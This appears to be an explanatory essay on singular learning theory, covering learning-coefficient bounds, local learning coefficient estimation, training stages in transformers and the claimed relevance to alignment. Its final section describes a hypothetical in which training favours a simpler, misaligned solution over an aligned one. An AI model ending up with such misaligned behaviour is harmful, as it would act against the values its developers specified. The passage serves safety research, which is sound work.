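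Nagayasu and Watanabe proved in 2023 that, for ReLU networks, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the model is. If the true function has ten inputs and one output and needs three hidden units, the smallest network has 37 parameters, so λ is at most 18.5. The same bound holds for a model with 1,000 hidden units, which has d = 12,001 parameters, whereas the BIC would use d/2 = 6,000.5 in place of λ.

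This is good evidence that simple truths have low λ in networks. It does not show that low λ implies simplicity, because an upper bound does not rule out complicated functions with low λ.

Parameter settings that compute the same function can also have different values of λ. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, analyse a linear network with three layers of weights and a true output of zero. In a version with 23 parameters, their formulas give three values of λ for settings that compute the same function: 1 where the last layer is zero, 3/2 where the middle layer is zero, and 5/2 where the first layer is zero. Of these three settings, the posterior puts the most weight near the one with the lowest λ, but a training run may end at any of them.

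Skalse's own explanation also relies on volume. He holds that the probability of randomly drawn parameters producing a given function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, and that gradient descent roughly samples from the draws that fit the data. A reader of *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* had proposed a similar explanation without algebraic geometry, in which the parameters are a finite string of bits and a function is simpler if more strings produce it.

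These accounts count parameters that compute a function exactly, or nearly so, while λ describes how the count shrinks as the tolerance tightens. They also have the gap that Skalse found in singular learning theory. As another commenter in the thread pointed out, the general argument shows only that complicated functions have low probability. It holds for any map that is itself simple to describe, including the polynomial fits that generalise badly, so it does not distinguish neural networks from those fits.

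### Classical guarantees and the limit of infinite data

Skalse also objects that a theorem about infinite data explains something that was never mysterious. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory already covers that case. A model's VC dimension, v, is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. A learner that minimises training error needs on the order of v/ε² examples, times a factor for the desired confidence, to come within ε of the best error its model allows. Any model with finite v therefore generalises given enough data.

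The VC guarantee can require a very large dataset. With v equal to a million and ε = 0.01, it needs on the order of ten billion examples. When a commenter raised the looseness of such bounds, Skalse replied that he was defending them only for datasets large enough to outweigh the inductive bias. The guarantee also covers the worst distribution that could have produced the data, while λ, as Foré notes, depends on the actual distribution and describes the average case. The VC dimension therefore does not make λ redundant, but neither theory, in this form, covers a large network with a modest dataset.

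Analyticity matters more when n goes to infinity. For the crossing valleys K = ½w₁²w₂², the low-loss region widens at the crossing, and in the limit almost all of its volume lies near the crossing. The loss K = ½·min(w₁², w₂²) has the same two lines of true parameters, but it isn't analytic because it has a crease where w₁² = w₂². At a loss of 5 × 10⁻¹³, with both parameters between −1 and 1, the central square of half-width 0.1 holds 69% of the low-loss volume in the analytic case and 10% in the creased one. Skalse makes the same point with another non-analytic loss, and adds that ReLU networks have non-analytic losses too.

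Murfet replied that only experiments can settle whether the infinite-data limit is informative at realistic n. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a later post, argues that the limit misleads in the opposite direction. It says that realistic training involves much more degeneracy than the singularities of the infinite-data loss imply, and that networks should generalise better than those singularities alone would predict.

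### Extensions to finite samples and other learners

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that Skalse and Carroll had identified as limits. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a guarantee for finite n. It covers Gibbs posteriors, which weight each parameter by exp(−ωn × average loss) for a chosen rate ω, and so include Bayesian learning at reduced strength. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess loss under the posterior is at most

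[2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn)] · [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀].

Here L is a constant from a condition on how much the loss varies. Regression satisfies this condition when predictions have size at most B and the noise is well-behaved with scale σ, in which case L = 32B² + 4σ².

The bound is loose. If B and σ are both 1, then L = 36, and even with the best choice of ω the bound has a factor of 144/n in front. In the ReLU example, λ is at most 18.5. At that value, the λ log n term alone contributes 2.5 with 10,000 examples and 0.04 with a million, while the squared error can never exceed 4.

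C₀ does not depend on n, but it can grow with the model. In one application, Wang and Yang fill in the missing entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices with inner dimension H. Their bound on C₀ grows like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, while λ is at most H(d₁ + d₂)/2. Unless n is enormous, the C₀ term is the larger one. So the theorem holds at finite n, but it does not show that λ is what matters at the sample sizes people use.

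Muta and Imaizumi drop the Bayesian learner. They consider any method whose output lands within a small distance r of a global minimum w₀, and show that with high probability its expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most

96√(2λMB/n) + Cr² + η,

where λ is the coefficient at w₀, B bounds the loss, M and C are constants of the model, and η is a margin that sets the confidence level. Gradient descent qualifies if it gets that close. Whether it does, and whether it prefers minima with low λ, are outside the theorem, so Carroll's postulate remains one. The proof also needs an analytic loss and a model that contains the truth. In Muta and Imaizumi's own tests on ReLU networks, where the loss is not analytic, the results did not clearly support the inequality between curvature and λ on which the bound rests.

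That inequality also weakens the case for λ. The proof first bounds the complexity near w₀ by the rank of the matrix of second derivatives, the measure Carroll had rejected, and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. Keeping the rank would give an equally valid bound that is never worse. The reason for preferring λ to the rank is the directions in which the loss is flatter than quadratic, but the proof accounts for them only through the term Cr², which does not shrink with more data.

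## Measuring the coefficient in trained networks, and its use in alignment

Mathematicians know λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. These cases show how far λ can fall below d/2 and give known values for testing estimators.

### Exact values and an upper bound

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession, with nothing nonlinear in between, so it computes a single linear map however many matrices it has. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives λ for any layer widths and any rank r of the true map, where the rank is the number of independent directions in its output. If every layer has width h, and the network has no bias terms and at least h − r weight matrices, Aoyagi's formula simplifies to

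λ = r(2h − r)/2 + (h − r)(h − r + 1)/4.

The first term is half the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices, and the second comes from the directions that the true map leaves unused. Ten matrices of size 10 × 10 have 1,000 parameters, so d/2 is 500. But λ is 50 if the true map has full rank, 45 if it has rank 5, and 27.5 if it is zero. The number of matrices does not appear in the formula, so a hundred matrices would have the same λ, but d/2 would be 5,000. Extra depth can even lower λ. When the true map is zero, λ is 50 for one matrix, 37.5 for two, and 27.5 for ten or more.

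*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* finds that λ can also fall with depth in small nonlinear networks, whose layers raise their inputs to a fixed power and share two weights. For each term w₁^α w₂^β of the loss, its algorithm marks the point (α, β) and everything above and to the right of it, then takes the convex hull of the marked area. The diagonal from the origin first meets this hull at a point (δ, δ), and in suitable coordinates λ = 1/δ. For Carroll's crossing valleys, ½w₁²w₂², the only term gives the point (2, 2), so λ is ½. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the diagonal meets the hull at (1, 1), so λ is 1.

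Whether the hull gives the correct λ depends on the coordinates. For example, (w₁ + w₂)² is a straight valley with λ = ½, but it has the same hull as the bowl, so the hull gives ½ only after w₁ + w₂ becomes a coordinate. The 2026 algorithm for finding such coordinates always stops, unlike an older procedure, which could run forever on some polynomials.

For wide nonlinear networks there is an upper bound. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, considers a network with M inputs, one layer of H tanh units and N outputs, when the true function is zero. If H is much larger than M and N, and n is much larger than H, then

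λ ≤ α · H^(M/(M+1)) · N^(1/(M+1)),

where α depends only on M. The parameter count is H(M + N), so d/2 grows in proportion to H, while the bound grows more slowly.

With one input and one output, an exact formula gives λ = 5 at H = 100, where d/2 = 100, and λ = 50 at H = 10,000, where d/2 = 10,000. Watanabe also considers freezing the incoming weights at random values and training only the outgoing ones. That model is regular, and its λ is HN/2, or 50 at H = 100. Training the incoming weights too doubles the number of trained parameters but cuts λ from 50 to 5. The incoming weights can then shrink towards zero, where tanh(bx) is almost equal to bx for every unit, so a hundred units behave almost like one.

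This advantage in growth rate nearly disappears when there are many inputs. With M = 100, the exponent of H is 0.99. Watanabe illustrates the formula with a network of 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, for which it gives a bound of about 13,737. But the formula holds only when H is large enough for many terms in the Taylor series of tanh to matter, and 100 inputs have 171,700 distinct cubic terms alone. For the same network, the inequality from which Watanabe derives the formula gives about 170,000, still well below d/2, which is a million. The zero function is also the easiest case, since every hidden unit is redundant.

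### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody has an exact λ for a trained language model. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the λ of a small neighbourhood around the trained parameters w*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start at w* and record the loss there.
2. Take a small step down the slope of the loss, measured on a random batch of examples and multiplied by n/log n. Add random noise and a pull back towards w*, whose strength is a setting called γ.
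3. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by n/log n.

In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂ = (n/log n) · (average nearby loss − Lₙ(w*)).

This works because of the volume law. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss at the sampled points has a probability density proportional to ε^(λ−1) · exp(−εn/log n). The mean of that distribution is λ divided by n/log n, so multiplying it by n/log n recovers λ. With a million examples, n/log n is about 72,000, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of 72. The calculation ignores the multiplicity and the pull towards w*, and assumes the sampler has explored the neighbourhood properly.

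The main test uses deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues report 545 runs on randomly built networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and widths up to 3,000. They chose the sampler settings separately for each size class. The estimates follow Aoyagi's values across the whole range, both at a known true parameter and at parameters that ordinary training found. Some sampling runs diverged.

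The test compares two different quantities, as the paper acknowledges. Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, the lowest among all true parameters, whereas the estimator measures the local coefficient at one of them. According to the paper, the two are not expected to differ much, but they can. For example, if a network multiplies ten 10 × 10 matrices and the true map is zero, one matrix can be zero and the other nine invertible. Near such a parameter, the loss behaves like the squared size of the first of these matrices, so the local coefficient is 50, while the global one is 27.5. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the estimator gets the scale of λ right, but weaker evidence that it resolves small differences.

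Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This supports the idea that simpler solutions generalise better, but it is a correlation, since the training settings affected both the LLC estimates and the accuracy. Only the differences in LLC estimates between runs are meaningful, because there is no known true value to calibrate them against.

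### Compressibility in the Pythia models

Compression offers an independent check on models too large for exact theory. A solution that needs little precision should survive coarse rounding of its weights. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints saved during training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and checkpoints from step 2,000 to 90,000. At each checkpoint, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

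This critical number increases with the LLC estimate. Straight-line fits account for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), but they leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, and the paper notes that plotting the critical number against the training step gives similar curves. So the fits don't show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the amount of training does. Comparing different models at equal loss and equal training time would be a harder test.

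Other kinds of compression gave less clear results. Replacing weight matrices with products of thinner ones mostly showed the expected trend, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. Removing attention heads at random gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The paper's theory does not explain the straight line either. It predicts that the number of *bits* per weight, the logarithm of the number of values, should be about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) for a loss tolerance ε. With an LLC of a few hundred and 6.9 billion parameters, the prediction is less than a millionth of a bit per weight. The formula describes very small tolerances, and a tolerance of 0.5 is too large for it.

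Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their LLC estimates, which are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, are unrealistic. One reason may be the multiplier they used. Sampling was unstable at the temperature corresponding to the prescribed multiplier, n/log n, so they used 30 instead. With that multiplier, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss at the sampled points is 3.3 above the trained model's loss, more than six times the tolerance in the rounding test. The estimates therefore describe a wide region around the model, while λ is defined in the limit as the excess loss goes to zero.

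### How much the sampler matters

Two papers from 2026 give further reasons to distrust the absolute values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes that no theorem guarantees the sampler converges, and offers its exact values for calibrating the sampler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adds that the estimator is probably biased however long it runs, by an amount that depends on the step size. Shrinking the steps over time can restore convergence in theory, but the standard practice is to keep them fixed.

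The LLC estimate also depends on γ, the strength of the pull towards w*. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler settings on one trained model and found a log-linear relationship between the estimate and γ at several step sizes. Some dependence is expected, because a weaker pull lets the sampler explore a larger region. But an LLC estimate is nearly meaningless unless the sampler settings are reported with it.

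The coefficient is even harder to measure at checkpoints from the middle of training, because the loss has a slope there and w* is not a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that when the loss is linear, the estimator returns a negative number whose size grows with the square of the sampling radius.

Cai's alternative uses the variance of the loss along the sampler's path, which needs no baseline at w*, but measuring the loss on small batches adds noise. In tests on five small networks that classify handwritten digits, this noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. After Cai subtracted it, the variance dipped in the middle of training and then rose in all five networks. The raw variance had shown only a decline between epochs 40 and 100, so noise can hide the turning points that researchers look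 for.

There is also no standard way to choose the settings. As recently as November 2026, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* picked them by trying a range of values on several checkpoints, and left the robustness of that procedure to future work. Researchers usually respond by comparing estimates only within one model, with the settings held fixed. That is reasonable if the bias stays roughly constant during training, but nobody has shown that it does.

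### Finding stages of training

Carroll's post makes no argument about alignment. The opening post of the sequence calls the application to alignment speculative and points to developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Researchers in that field now use the LLC, partly because of a paper Carroll co-wrote.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues studied two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned in-context linear regression, which means inferring a new linear rule from the example pairs in each input. Carroll helped with the code, experiments and analysis for the regression model.

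The method estimates the LLC at many checkpoints and treats each plateau in the curve as a boundary between stages. This choice is based on an analogy with Bayesian learning, where the posterior can jump from a simple region to a more accurate and more complex one as data accumulate. The paper then looks for changes in the network that match the stages.

In the first stage, which lasted 900 steps, the language model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. In the second, which ended at step 6,500, it learned common longer phrases and began to use the position of each fragment. Over the third and fourth, which ended at step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, which continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copying what came next. Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in the fifth and last stage.

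The regression model first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, its predictions on unusually large inputs got worse. The ordinary test loss did not reveal this, because predictions on typical inputs kept improving. The LLC estimate fell sharply over the same period, and many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. Measures based on the second derivatives of the loss did not show clear stage boundaries in this model.

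These stages are the best evidence that the LLC can reveal something the loss does not, and the researchers found similar stages when they repeated the training with different random seeds. They used the LLC curve to decide when to look for changes, but most of their interpretation came from measurements designed for each task, such as a score for how well the model uses earlier examples. Hoogland and colleagues leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. They also have no full theoretical account of the stages in which the LLC falls, since it rises in the Bayesian transitions that motivated the method.

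### The argument for alignment

Carroll is also a co-author of *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of why this work should matter for safety. The paper starts by observing that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. They can then behave differently on new inputs, even though tests resembling the training data can't tell them apart. Most alignment methods, including fine-tuning on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. The paper argues that developers therefore need to know how data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines behaviour in new situations.

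Suppose the aligned solution has the lowest loss on the training data, while a simpler, misaligned solution has a slightly higher loss but a lower learning coefficient, λ. The free energy increases with both loss and λ, so the Bayesian posterior puts more weight on the misaligned solution until the dataset is large enough for the difference in loss to dominate. A developer could therefore specify the right behaviour exactly and still get a simplified version of it. The authors think human values are especially vulnerable to this because they involve many exceptions and edge cases, and a simple rule of thumb would get them mostly right.

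The preference for low λ, which helps explain why neural networks generalise, is the source of the danger here. The scenario also assumes that gradient descent behaves like the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gap, and cite a 2025 study led by Carroll as evidence that the pattern occurs in practice. In that study, transformers learning in-context regression first approached a solution that generalised, with a lower estimated LLC, and later settled on one that memorised the training tasks, with a higher LLC. Longer training thus had an effect similar to that of more data in the Bayesian theory, although in this case the simpler solution was the one that generalised.

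The paper considers two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for improving capabilities. The paper responds that tinkerers built the first steam engines, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures. This analogy shows that theory can become necessary, but not that this particular theory will. The second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand in the required depth, which the paper accepts is quite plausible.

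Even a perfect measurement of λ would not be enough to predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data, which is what a safety assurance needs most. λ measures how precisely a solution's parameters must be set, and solutions with very different behaviour can need the same precision. In the scenario above, the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" are assumptions that cannot be derived from the formula. The experimental results are also mixed, since a lower LLC went with better test accuracy in the image classifier but with growing fragility on unusual inputs in the regression transformer.
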